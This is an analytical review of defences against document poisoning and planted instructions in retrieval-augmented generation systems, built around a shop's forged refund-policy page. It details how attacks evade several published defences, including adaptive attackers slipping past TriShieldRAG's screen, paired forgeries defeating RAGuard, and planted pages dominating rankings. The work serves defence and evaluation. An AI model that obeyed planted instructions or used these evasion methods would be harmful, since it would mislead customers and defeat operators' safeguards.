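Planted text can make a model consistently wrong. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025) used a language model to rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions with plausible errors. Three models then answered each question 15 times. With the false passages, many questions got almost no correct answers. The models had mostly answered some of these questions correctly without any passage, and on those their uncertainty stayed low even though their answers were now wrong.

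The entropy check depends on the model's answers varying. The nonsense in Yao and colleagues' experiment raised entropy because no clear continuation followed from it, but a well-written forgery supplies one. With the shop's fake policy, the assistant would probably say 60 days in all ten attempts. The semantic entropy would then be zero, the same as if the assistant had read the real policy and said 30 days every time.

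A mixed search result would be easier to detect. If the search returned both policies, half of the assistant's answers might be 30 days and the other half 60, which would raise the semantic entropy to 0.69. An employee could then compare the two pages. But a forger could remove that signal by making the fake page rank well above the real one.

Another option is to compare the model's uncertainty with and without the retrieved documents, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues do to decide whether a model should rely on its memory. This can help with general knowledge, where the model may have a confident answer without the documents. It would not expose the forged policy, because the assistant is unsure of the refund period until it reads a page, and either the real page or the forged one would remove that uncertainty.

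Reading the model's internal state is more promising, since Zhou, Medina and Chawla found that classifiers trained on it detected unreliable answers better than uncertainty scores did. Part of that success may come from questions where the false passage contradicted something the model had learned in training. The shop's refund period was probably never in the training data, so the forged page would not contradict anything the model had learned.

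## The Tampere evaluation agent, one trust score for facts and poisoned documents

An uncertainty score measures how sure a model is of its answer, not whether any document supports it. A fact-consistency check compares the answer with the documents, but must assume the documents are genuine. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this assumption in *Trustworthy RAG*. Their group at Tampere University in Finland built an evaluation agent that checks an answer against the retrieved documents, looks for signs of tampering in those documents, and combines the results in one trust score.

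### Checking an answer against its sources

Entailment checkers usually split the answer into claims, pair each claim with source text, estimate whether the text supports it, and combine the results. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer asking about a free trial. According to the source, the trial lasts 14 days and only the free-trial plan can be extended. Only new users are eligible, they must verify their identity, and they may ask for one seven-day extension. The model's answer contains five claims.

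| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Entailed |
| Verified new users can extend the trial once, by 7 days | Entailed |
| The trial includes priority email support | Not in the source |

A language model first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. The model doesn't see the source at this stage, so the source can't influence how it words the claims. It has to keep negations, quantities and dates, because dropping one can change what a claim means.

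The system then cuts the source into overlapping chunks and compares each claim with each chunk. A contradiction in any chunk outweighs support elsewhere. Otherwise, one supporting chunk is enough to count the claim as supported. In the example, the claim about extending the trial depends on three sentences, and no single chunk contains all three, so the claim looks unsupported until a second pass checks it against the whole source. *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) identifies evidence scattered over several retrieved documents as a particular problem for small checkers.

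An entailment classifier estimates support by dividing its probability among three options: the source entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A general language model can do the same job if the system prompts it to say whether the source supports the claim and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) adds a test of the checker's consistency. If the source supports "the shop accepts returns for 30 days", it should also support a version with synonyms and contradict a version with the opposite meaning. Each wrong verdict adds a penalty to the claim's score.

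Most systems judge a whole answer by its worst claim, since a customer can lose money over one wrong sentence among nine right ones. This makes it hard for long answers to pass. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of good claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40% of flawless answers that contain ten claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### How accurate current checkers are

Models still add unsupported material to their answers even when they are given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 summarization leaderboard on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

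The most common test for checkers is RAGTruth, a collection of answers that six older models wrote from supplied documents. People marked the unsupported passages in these answers. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* combines RAGTruth with ten other collections. The table gives RAGTruth results from Hobbs and Hinson; Mulakkayala and colleagues; Yu and colleagues; Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*; and Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*.

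| Checker | Material | Measure | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Claims | Balanced accuracy | 90.5% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| GauntletScore | Claims | Balanced accuracy | 87.8% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| Language model as judge | Sentences | AUC | 0.853 | Bouke |
| MiniCheck | Sentences | AUC | 0.831 | Bouke |
| Entailment classifier | Sentences | AUC | 0.721 | Bouke |
| RT4CHART | Answers, with revised labels | F1 | 0.845 | Yu and colleagues |
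| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | Answers | F1 | 0.788 | Mulakkayala and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | Answers to questions only | F1 | 0.671 | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Answers to questions only | F1 | 0.617 | Chen and colleagues |

Scores are comparable only if they use the same measure and material. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max both average 79.5% on this measure across all 11 collections. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells GauntletScore, but they have published its verdicts on every claim so that others can check the score. The best average in a table in *HalluGuard: Evidence-Grounded Small Reasoning Models* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) was 77.6%, so the field has gained about two points in a year.

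Balanced accuracy ignores how rare unsupported claims are. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore passed 84.9% of supported claims and caught 90.8% of unsupported ones, but only 1,269 of the 16,371 claims were unsupported. It therefore rejected about 1,150 unsupported claims and 2,280 supported ones, so only a third of its rejections were correct according to the labels.

Some of those rejections counted as wrong are probably right, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors. Yu and colleagues describe a review that raised the number of marked passages in 408 answers from 86 to 865. In their own review of a larger set, they found errors in 676 answers that had no marks. One answer had turned "100 people", of whom five were crew, into "100 passengers and 5 crew". But they used a language model to select the answers for review, so the new labels may favour checkers that use language models.

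RT4CHART's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. On the 408 answers, its F1 is 0.776, against 0.424 for the best of four rival systems. A single prompt to GPT-4o mini, the model inside RT4CHART, scores 0.727. The claim-by-claim procedure only slightly improves the verdict on a whole answer, but it is much better at finding the faulty words, with an F1 of 0.404 against 0.081.

Detectors catch artificial errors far more easily than natural ones. The fine-tuned Mistral model that scored 0.671 on RAGTruth had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, for which researchers told a model to write false answers. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports the same pattern for a detector that uses a model's activations, with an AUC of 0.83 on RAGTruth and almost 1.0 on HaluEval. Buyers therefore need to know which kind of error a vendor's figures cover.

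The fine-tuned model and the judge also did worse on longer sources. On a new collection by Chen and colleagues, the fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.725 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.504 for those over 5,000, while the judge's fell from 0.712 to 0.621. Individual human annotators were right only about 77% of the time on this collection.

None of these scores measures truth. Bouke points out that a checker does not flag a sentence that is faithful to a wrong passage, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Even a perfect checker would pass Tuesday's forged "60 days", so the Tampere agent also examines the documents.

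### Five signs of a poisoned document

Giri and colleagues assume an attacker who can add or change documents but cannot access the model, the user's message or the agent. For each retrieved document, a detector combines five signals into a probability that the document is poisoned.

| Signal | What the detector looks for |
|---|---|
| Wording | Phrases that override instructions or introduce a contradiction |
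| Structure | Excessive capitals or suspicious repetition |
| Consistency within the document | A second half that contradicts the first |
| Consistency between documents | A contradiction with other retrieved documents |
| Outliers | An embedding far from the average of the retrieved documents |

The overall poison probability P is an average of these probabilities, weighted by how closely each document matches the question:

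P = Σ wᵢPᵢ, where wᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the similarity between document i and the question. The weighting keeps a suspicious but barely relevant page from getting a good answer flagged, but it can also hide a single bad page. Suppose the kettle question retrieves the forged policy with a similarity of 0.8 and four harmless pages with similarities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The forgery's weight is 0.8 / 2.0, or 0.4. Even if the detector gave the forgery a probability of 1 and each of the other pages 0.1, P would be only 0.46.

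The reported values don't fit this formula well. For questions whose documents contained planted instructions, the average P was about 0.99. A weighted average can be that high only if almost every retrieved document looks poisoned, yet Giri and colleagues poisoned only 30% of the collection. The software may combine the documents in some other way.

### The trust score

The agent calculates its trust score T from three numbers between 0 and 1:

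T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how well the documents support the answer, C measures how well they agree with one another, and P is the poison probability. The agent trusts an answer if T is at least 0.5.

A high P can lower T by at most 0.25, because it affects only the last term. Even if the detector gives the documents the highest possible poisoning score, an answer that matches its sources perfectly would still score 0.75 if those sources also agree with one another. In the example that Giri and colleagues give, P is 0.9 but T is 0.59, so the agent would trust the answer. F and C together contribute 0.565 of that score.

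They therefore added a correction. When P is above 0.70, the agent multiplies T by

d(P) = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.70) / 0.30

This factor falls steadily from 1 at P = 0.70 to 0.6 at P = 1. In the example, d(0.9) is 0.733, which reduces T from 0.59 to 0.43, so the agent now flags the answer.

An answer with a high P can still pass after the correction. If F and C are both 1 and P is 0.9, the correction lowers T from 0.775 to 0.57, which is still a pass. Several planted pages that support one another could produce this combination of high agreement and high suspicion. The agent flags every answer, whatever the other scores, only when P is above about 0.96.

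F has its own problems because it comes from BART-large-MNLI, an older entailment classifier that compares the whole answer with each document instead of splitting the answer into claims. Giri and colleagues found that the classifier gave a contradiction probability of about 0.99 to texts that were merely on a different topic. They therefore made F depend on entailment alone and set it to 0.5 if no document clearly entails the answer.

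These choices make the agent a poor detector of hallucinations. On Monday, the page about delivery times neither supports nor rules out "60 days", so F would be 0.5. If the retrieved pages agreed with one another and looked clean (C = 1 and P = 0), T would be 0.80. Even with F = 0, T would be 0.60. The study doesn't test hallucination detection, because it labels poisoned documents but not wrong answers.

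Suppose on Tuesday the search finds both the forged policy and the real one. The forged page entails the answer, so F could be close to 1, and the real page would not lower F by contradicting the answer. The disagreement should lower C. But with F at 1, T would fall below 0.5 only if P were above 0.6, even with C at 0.

### Results on 100 samples

Giri and colleagues built their main test from TruthfulQA, pairing each question with a short document that contained the question and its correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B answered 50 questions from the clean collection, then the same 50 after the researchers poisoned 30% of the documents. Each run had 100 samples, about 15 of them poisoned, so a system that trusted everything would be 85% accurate.

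They tried four kinds of poisoning separately and then a mixture.

| Change to the document | Recall | 95% interval | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 100% | 79.6–100% | 96.8% |
| Added contradiction | 53.3% | 30.1–75.2% | 66.7% |
| Misleading qualifiers | 20.0% | 7.0–45.2% | 33.3% |
| Swapped names or numbers | 0% | 0–20.4% | 0% |
| Mixture | 40.0% | 19.8–64.3% | 57.1% |

On the mixture, accuracy was 91%, with a 95% interval of 83.8–95.2%, and the interval for F1 was 25.0–80.0%. The agent flagged six samples, all of them poisoned, so it classified six more samples correctly than it would have by trusting everything. Its precision was 100%, but six correct flags out of six are compatible with a true precision as low as 61%, by the same statistical method the researchers used for the other proportions.

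Recall was 40% in all five repeats of the mixed run. The researchers used the same randomly chosen poisoned documents each time, so the repeats show that changes in the wording of the model's answers made little difference. The agent might catch more or less than 40% of a different set.

The perfect recall on planted instructions needs a similar qualification, because the attack adds a phrase that overrides instructions and the detector has rules for such phrases. The study did not test adaptive attackers.

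Samples with swapped names and numbers most resemble the shop's forged policy. Their average P was about 0.32, far below the level that triggers correction. The shop might have a slightly better chance than the 0% suggests, because Giri and colleagues changed documents in place and left no true copy, whereas the shop's real policy is still in the document store and might contradict the forgery if the search finds both.

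Giri and colleagues say the true recall may be higher, because they count a poisoned document as missed even if the search never retrieved it. The search probably missed few poisoned documents in this test, though, since each one contained the question used for the search.

### What each part of the score contributed

The researchers also recalculated the results of the mixed run with parts of the score removed. The table converts their percentages into counts.

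| Score | Poisoned samples caught (of 15) | False alarms (of 85) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment only | 0 | 1 | 84% | 0% |
| Entailment and consistency | 2 | 3 | 84% | 20.0% |
| Poison detector only | 8 | 2 | 91% | 64.0% |
| All three, without the correction | 2 | 0 | 87% | 23.5% |
| All three, with the correction | 6 | 0 | 91% | 57.1% |

Entailment alone caught no poisoned samples, and the one sample it flagged was clean. When a model repeats a false document's claim, the document entails the answer, so F is high. A poisoned sample can also go unflagged if the model ignores the false document and uses a genuine one, because F is then rightly high.

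The poison detector did better alone than as part of the full score, with an F1 of 64.0% against 57.1%. Adding the other two parts, F and C, removed two false alarms, which gave the full score perfect precision, but also lost two correct detections. With only 15 poisoned samples, a difference of two could easily be chance. Four of the full score's six detections came from the correction, which depends only on P, so the main effect of F and C was to reduce the number of samples the poison detector flagged.

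Whether that restraint is worthwhile depends on how common poisoning is. The detector alone raised two false alarms in 85 samples, a rate of 2.4%. If one question in a thousand involved a poisoned document, it would raise about 44 false alarms for every poisoned case it caught. The full score might do much better, but its zero false alarms in 85 samples are compatible with a true rate of about 4%.

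Changing the weights would not help much. When Giri and colleagues varied each weight by up to 0.10, F1 stayed between 54.5% and 57.1%. The larger problem is that a weighted sum lets a good score on one question make up for a bad score on another. An answer should have to pass two separate checks, one for whether the documents support it and one for whether the documents are genuine. A better way to combine the scores would be Prakash and colleagues' rule, which blocks a message if any score crosses its own threshold.

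GauntletScore instead combines evidence by adjusting odds. It starts at even odds that a claim is true, and each reading by one of its three models multiplies the odds by a limited amount. If one reading multiplied them by 4 and another by 3, the odds would be 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. Evidence that shares an origin counts only once, and a contradiction counts only if two models agree on it. The first rule could help against forgeries, since ten copies of a fake policy should carry no more weight than one. Hobbs and Hinson's test can't show whether it does, because the system received only one source text for each claim.

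### Why the cut-off depends on the answering model

The agent did much worse when Qwen 3.5 35B wrote the answers. In a test with three retrieved documents, accuracy fell to 71%, below the 85% that trusting every sample would score, and the agent raised 21 to 23 false alarms on 85 clean samples. Qwen's answers were longer and more hedged. An opening such as "Based on the provided context" makes it harder for the entailment classifier to match an answer with a document, even if every fact is right. Clean samples averaged a trust score of about 0.64 with Qwen and 0.83 with Llama, so a cut-off of 0.5 that suits Llama rejects many good answers from Qwen.

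Size doesn't explain the difference. Mistral 7B, a fifth the size of Qwen, reached 87% accuracy with the standard cut-off.

Giri and colleagues then set a separate cut-off for each model by scoring samples known to be clean and choosing the score that a tenth of them would fall below. They tested these cut-offs on other samples, with a larger share of poisoned ones than before.

| Answering model | New cut-off | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at new cut-off | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at new cut-off |
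|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 84.1% | 83.0% | 57.3% | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 79.3% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.43 | 65.5% | 74.5% | 44.7% | 45.0% |

The new cut-off raised Qwen's accuracy but lowered that of the other two models. The study describes the results as competitive with the baseline, but its figures imply that about 26% of these samples were poisoned, so trusting every sample would be about 74% accurate, almost the same as the agent with Qwen or Mistral. The scores are somewhat informative, with AUCs between 0.73 and 0.81 for the three models, but a shop that changed its answering model would have to set the cut-off again.

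Other measures of support may also depend on the model that wrote the answer. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) used embeddings to measure how well retrieved passages supported answers in RAGTruth. Grounded answers scored higher than hallucinated ones for three Llama 2 models, but lower for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-4's hallucinations could closely follow the wording of the passages while adding something false. But the differences were small, and the test set probably contained only about six hallucinated answers from GPT-4.

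A cut-off is easier to choose if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of answers with a hallucination score of 0.8 are hallucinations. T is not calibrated, so a T of 0.5 doesn't mean that an answer has an even chance of being sound.

Scores that look like probabilities can be badly calibrated too. Mulakkayala and colleagues used a language model to estimate the probability that a source supported each claim, and flagged claims that scored below 0.50 as unsupported. This caught 85.8% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, but the annotators had marked only 40.1% of the flagged claims. They had marked only 46.4% of the claims that scored below 0.10, whereas more than 90% of those claims would have been unsupported if the score were calibrated. RAGTruth's missing labels probably account for part of the gap.

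*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) shows how to calibrate a combined score. Two entailment models compare the answer with its source, and a simple classifier learns from labelled examples how to weigh their outputs along with measures such as word overlap. A final step adjusts the scores to match how often answers with each score were hallucinated. After this adjustment, the scores differed from the hallucination rates by an average of about one percentage point or less, although Goswami and Kurra seem to have measured this on the same predictions they used for the adjustment.

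They still needed different cut-offs for summaries (0.377), questions (0.395) and dialogue (0.421). But calibration lets an operator set aside the cases the system is least sure about, which a shop could send to a person. When Goswami and Kurra left out roughly the least certain tenth, precision on summaries rose from 71.2% to 79.8%. All these results come from HaluEval, so natural errors would probably be harder to sort.

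### Other documents and the cost of checking

The Tampere agent transferred poorly to FEVER, the collection of factual claims that the Southampton group also used. Its accuracy was 73%, 12 points below the baseline. Giri and colleagues give no interval, but the method they used elsewhere gives about 64–81%, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The average trust scores of clean and poisoned samples differed by only 0.035, compared with 0.225 in the main test. The scores overlap too much for any cut-off to separate the two groups well.

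The researchers also tried the agent on 40 rules for writing secure software, the sort of guidance a programming assistant might retrieve. It again caught every planted instruction, but it missed every added contradiction and every misleading qualifier. On a mixture of attacks, it caught one poisoned sample in 12.

It did catch 7 of 12 swapped names or numbers, which Giri and colleagues attribute to conflicts between an altered rule and related ones. But the improvement came with false alarms on 17 of 68 clean samples, a quarter of the good advice. A programmer who saw that many warnings would probably start to ignore them.

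The checks added about 14.7 seconds per question with five retrieved documents, because the entailment classifier ran up to 20 times on a CPU. The 20 runs are consistent with five comparisons within documents, ten between pairs of documents and five between documents and the answer. Giri and colleagues describe the computation as growing in proportion to the number of documents, but the number of pairs grows faster, so ten documents would need 65 runs. They expect a GPU to reduce the delay to under two seconds, which a customer might accept.

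The shop could avoid most of the delay by checking a page when somebody adds it to the document store, a use that Giri and colleagues also suggest. This is possible because the poison signals don't need a question or an answer. An employee could compare a new returns policy with existing pages on the same subject before it went live, and the change from 30 days to 60 would be easy to notice. The agent could help find those pages, but it would have to compare only closely related ones, because its classifier tends to label any two texts on different subjects as contradictory.

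## TriShieldRAG, three layers that failed together

If a system uses separate checks instead of one combined score like the Tampere agent's, an attacker should have to beat every check, unless they all fail for the same reason. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a RAG defence with three separate layers and tested it against an attacker who knew the design. Once the attacker got past the first layer, the other two failed together.

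TriShieldRAG targets planted falsehoods, such as the shop's forged returns policy, not planted instructions. The result matters for both because both reach the model inside a retrieved document. Three models that read the same page could all repeat its false refund period and obey any instructions planted in it.

### A screen, a ranking and a vote

The first layer screens each document before it enters the collection. It checks for repetitive wording, patterns typical of known attacks and an embedding far from the collection's average, and it blocks any document that scores at least 0.5. The embedding check did nothing in the tests because the software never calculated the average. The layer scores each document separately, so several forged pages can't make one another look more believable.

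The second layer ranks the five documents that the search returns for a question. Each document gets a trust score:

trust = 0.45s + 0.35c + 0.20r

Here s is the operator's trust in the source, c measures how many of the document's words also appear in the other retrieved documents, and r is the document's relevance to the question. Relevance has the smallest weight because attackers write their documents to match the question. The system drops any document that scores below 0.35.

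A trusted source has an s of 1, an unknown source 0.5 and a source marked as untrustworthy 0.1. Suppose the shop's forged policy page comes from an unknown source, with c = 0.8 and r = 0.9. Its trust score is 0.685, so it stays. It would stay even if the shop had marked the source as untrustworthy, because its score would be 0.505.

In the third layer, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 all answer the question from the remaining documents. If at least two agree, the customer gets the answer they agreed on. Otherwise, the system removes the least trusted third of the documents, searches again and holds a second vote, whose result is final. A question can need six model calls instead of one.

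### A fixed attack and an adaptive one

Mohanty and colleagues tested the system on Natural Questions, a set of search questions paired with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. For each of 100 questions, they added five false documents published with the PoisonedRAG attack, all supporting the same wrong answer. They also ran the test on HotpotQA. Attack success is the share of questions on which the system gave the attacker's answer.

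| Collection | Attack | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Fixed | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Fixed | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adaptive | 86% | 85% |

The screen accounted for nearly all of the success against the fixed attack. On Natural Questions, it blocked the planted documents for 99 of the 100 questions, leaving only one question for which they could reach the ranking and the vote. Every planted document scored exactly 0.5, the lowest score the screen blocked, so a screen that blocked only scores above 0.5 would have let them all through.

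The adaptive attacker knew how the screen worked and got all 500 planted documents past it, without access to the search system or the models. The ranking and the vote then gave no protection. On Natural Questions, the defended system did 6 points worse than the undefended one.

That 6-point penalty may not apply elsewhere. It varied little over four runs, but every run used the same 100 questions, and there was no such penalty on HotpotQA. Part of the difference could also come from the weaker models in TriShieldRAG's vote, since the undefended system used a single model. TriShieldRAG did worse on some questions and better on others. When asked who proposed evolution in 1859, it gave the attacker's answer, Albert Einstein, in all four runs, while the undefended system never did. But the undefended system answered "firewall" every time it was asked for the general term for harmful software,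 and TriShieldRAG never gave that answer.

Comparing the two systems under the same attack also slightly understates the benefit of the defence, because a real attacker can choose between attacks. On Natural Questions, the fixed attack works best against an undefended system, at 79%, while the adaptive attack works best against TriShieldRAG, at 62%. The defence therefore lowered the attacker's best result by 17 points on that dataset, and by 4 on HotpotQA. The screen probably explains the reduction, since the changes needed to evade it made the planted documents less effective. An operator that kept the screen and dropped the vote might do just as well for a fraction of the cost, although a more skilled attacker might find a way past the screen that keeps the documents fully effective.

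Published injection defences have mostly failed under adaptive testing too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. *PIArena* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones against nearly every defence it covers.

### How planted documents take over the ranking

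The ranking and the vote both depend on the retrieved documents as a group. The ranking rewards a document for sharing words with the others, which works while most of them are genuine. But documents written to support one false claim share many words. If there are enough of them, they look more consistent than the genuine ones and rise in the ranking.

Mohanty and colleagues had predicted this would happen when planted documents made up half of the retrieved set. On Natural Questions, they measured the tipping point at 0.214, or just over one document in five. As a check, they split the questions into halves and got 0.209 and 0.219. The tipping point was 0.251 on HotpotQA but 0.558 on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages.

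The difference seems to depend partly on how similar the genuine documents are to one another. MS MARCO's short passages contain many stock phrases, so they support one another better in the ranking. Mohanty and colleagues tried to express this as a formula based on the average similarity within each group of documents. They used it to predict a tipping point below 0.214 for MS MARCO, but the prediction was badly wrong and they withdrew the formula. An operator therefore has to measure the tipping point on its own documents. The shop can't assume that two forged pages in five are safe just because they are a minority.

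Approximate search can also increase the influence of planted documents. Large collections usually need it because it is faster, but it misses some relevant documents. At the fastest setting tested, it missed so many genuine passages that a planted share of 0.20 had the effect of a share of about 0.26, which is past the tipping point on Natural Questions. Slower settings nearly eliminated the problem.

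The ranking failed even though the test gave it an unrealistic advantage. The researchers had marked every planted document as coming from an untrustworthy source, which a real operator could do only after identifying the forgeries. When four of the five documents were planted, a planted document still received the highest trust score for 32% of the questions from Natural Questions and 63% of those from HotpotQA.

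### Three models that read the same pages

To study the vote, the researchers built sets of five documents and varied how many were planted. Agreement is the average share of the trust-weighted vote that went to the winning answer. The last column counts the questions, out of 100, on which the system discarded a genuine document before its second vote.

| Planted documents | Attack success | Agreement | Genuine document discarded |
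|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

Agreement between the models was highest, at 0.96, when all the documents were false and 99% of attacks succeeded. The models came from three companies and were trained differently, but they received the same documents. When those documents all give the same wrong answer, agreement between the models is not evidence that the answer is true.

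Mohanty and colleagues go further and describe agreement as anti-correlated with correctness, but their figures don't support this. From zero to four planted documents, agreement fell as attack success rose, and only the last row breaks the pattern. Agreement seems to measure whether the documents conflict. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning that the retrieved set mixes genuine and false documents, but high agreement could mean that they are all genuine or all false.

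The researchers' explanation of the second vote is also hard to reconcile with the table. They argue that the ranking puts genuine documents at the bottom, so when the models disagree, the system discards those documents and votes again on the remaining forgeries. But the system never discarded a genuine document when three or more forgeries were planted. It discarded genuine documents most often when there was no attack, because the three models had worded the same fact differently and the system treated this as disagreement. The simpler explanation for most of the failures is that the models gave the answer found in the majority of their documents.

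On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out that the documents contradicted one another, but the two smaller models outvoted it. Giving more weight to more trusted models sent such cases to a second vote but did not change the outcome. A team with one strong model might do better using it alone than adding two weaker ones.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that independence comes from isolating the documents, not from using models by different companies. Three other defences apply this idea to different degrees. Suppose, for example, the search for the kettle question returns five pages. The returns policy, a help page and the terms of sale give 30 days, a delivery page doesn't mention returns, and the forged policy gives 60 days.

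### RAGuard removes one document at a time

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, look for the document that has the most suspicious influence on the answer. The model first answers from all five pages, then answers five more times, each time with a different page missing. The score for each page is

A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH)

where s is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without that page, and ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the page is missing. The system discards the page with the highest score.

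Suppose the model, given all five pages, answers "60 days" because the forged page addresses the question most directly. Without that page, the answer changes to "30 days". The two answers are worded almost identically, so s might be 0.9. If uncertainty falls by 0.4, the forged page scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Removing any other page leaves the answer at 60 days, so that page scores near zero. The system therefore discards the forged page and answers 30 days.

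This stops working if the forger adds a second page. When either forged page is missing, the other still produces "60 days", so neither stands out. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this as the method's main weakness. They propose removing suspicious pages one by one and repeating the test each time, but haven't measured whether this works. It probably wouldn't help if the first round can't identify either forgery.

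The method can also discard the best page when there is no attack. If only one page gave the refund period, removing it would change the answer more than removing any other, so the system might treat it as suspicious.

On Natural Questions, with 10% of the documents poisoned, RAGuard reduced attack success from 10.1% to zero. Attack success was also zero in every other defended test on that collection. The starting rate was far lower than TriShieldRAG's 79% because the forgeries were simpler and at most one appeared among the five retrieved documents. Each test included 33 to 190 questions open to attack, and even zero successes in 190 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

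RAGuard has a second layer, a search model trained to rank poisoned documents lower. By itself, this layer reduced attack success only to 7.2%, so the zero result comes from the removal test. The removal test needs six model calls for five documents and eleven for ten, although an operator that runs its own model can run most of them in parallel.

Kumar and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker or the PoisonedRAG documents, and they excluded planted instructions. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate RAG defences by how many known attacks the defences stop. RAGuard's zero and TriShieldRAG's 1% are both results of this kind.

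### RobustRAG answers from each document separately

RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), has the model answer the question from each document separately and then combines the answers. For the kettle question, the model answers "30 days" from three pages, "I don't know" from the delivery page and "60 days" from the forged page.

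One way to combine the answers is to count the keywords in them. Each keyword counts only once per answer, so repeating a claim on a forged page doesn't give it more weight. If the system keeps only keywords that appear in at least two answers, it keeps "30 days" and drops "60 days". The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without the pages in its prompt.

The cut-off has to suit the number of documents. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set it to three or a fifth of the number of answers, whichever is smaller, not counting any "I don't know". With ten answers, the cut-off is two. With the four answers in the kettle example, it is 0.8, so "60 days" would pass the cut-off even if it appeared only once. A shop that retrieves only five pages would need a stricter setting.

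Isolation lets us prove that some answers are safe. In a simple vote, each forged page can add only one vote. If "30 days" has three votes, one or two forged pages can't overturn it. The proof holds whatever the attacker writes, so it covers even an attacker who knows everything about the system. For keywords, Xiang and colleagues work out every set that an attacker could cause to survive, and check that the model answers correctly from each.

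With one planted passage among ten, RobustRAG was guaranteed to answer 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 26% to 36% of Natural Questions. The guarantee covers the worst possible attack, so results against actual attacks are much better. Xiang and colleagues also tested RobustRAG on planted instructions, which the tests of TriShieldRAG, RAGuard and TRIS left out. The table gives attack success on Natural Questions for the keyword method.

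| Model | Planted text | No defence | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Instruction | 85% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | Falsehood | 37% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B | Instruction | 93% | 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | Falsehood | 38% | 9% |

The method works about equally well on both because it limits a document's influence without having to recognise what is wrong with it. These attacks were not designed to beat RobustRAG. With Mistral, the system answered 62% to 64% of the questions correctly under attack, but the guarantee covered only 26%. A better attack might succeed on some of the questions that it answered correctly but that the guarantee did not cover.

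RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Ten separate calls don't take ten times as long, because each reads only one passage.

A more serious drawback is that some questions need several documents. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) objects that RobustRAG works only if each genuine document can answer the question by itself and the search finds far more genuine documents than planted ones. If a customer asks whether she can return a kettle from the spring sale, one page may say that sale items follow the normal policy and another may give the 30-day limit, so neither page is enough alone. RobustRAG can process pages in small groups to reduce this problem, but one forged page then affects a whole group, so the guarantee covers fewer questions.

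### TRIS compares each document with the model's memory

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that filters 50 retrieved documents in three layers before the model writes its answer. The first layer groups the documents by meaning and keeps the largest group. The second removes documents that are structured like known attacks. An optional third layer checks whether each document is consistent with the model's existing knowledge.

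The consistency layer first asks the model to answer the question from memory, then has it check each document separately against that answer. The layer removes a document only if the contradiction is strong and there is no sign that the facts have legitimately changed. Suppose five documents say where the Titanic sank, and one gives the Pacific instead of the Atlantic. The model's answer from memory is the Atlantic, so the layer removes the false document. It could also remove four false documents out of five, because it doesn't go by the majority.

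For the kettle question, the layer would keep all five pages, because the model has never learned the shop's refund period. Bin Munir and colleagues tested this situation with ten questions about events after the model's training. The layer made no judgement on any of them and removed no genuine documents. That is a sensible way to fail, but it leaves the other two layers to check a company's private documents.

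On Natural Questions, attack success was as follows.

| Attack | No defence | Clustering and structural filter | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 67% | 3% | 9% |
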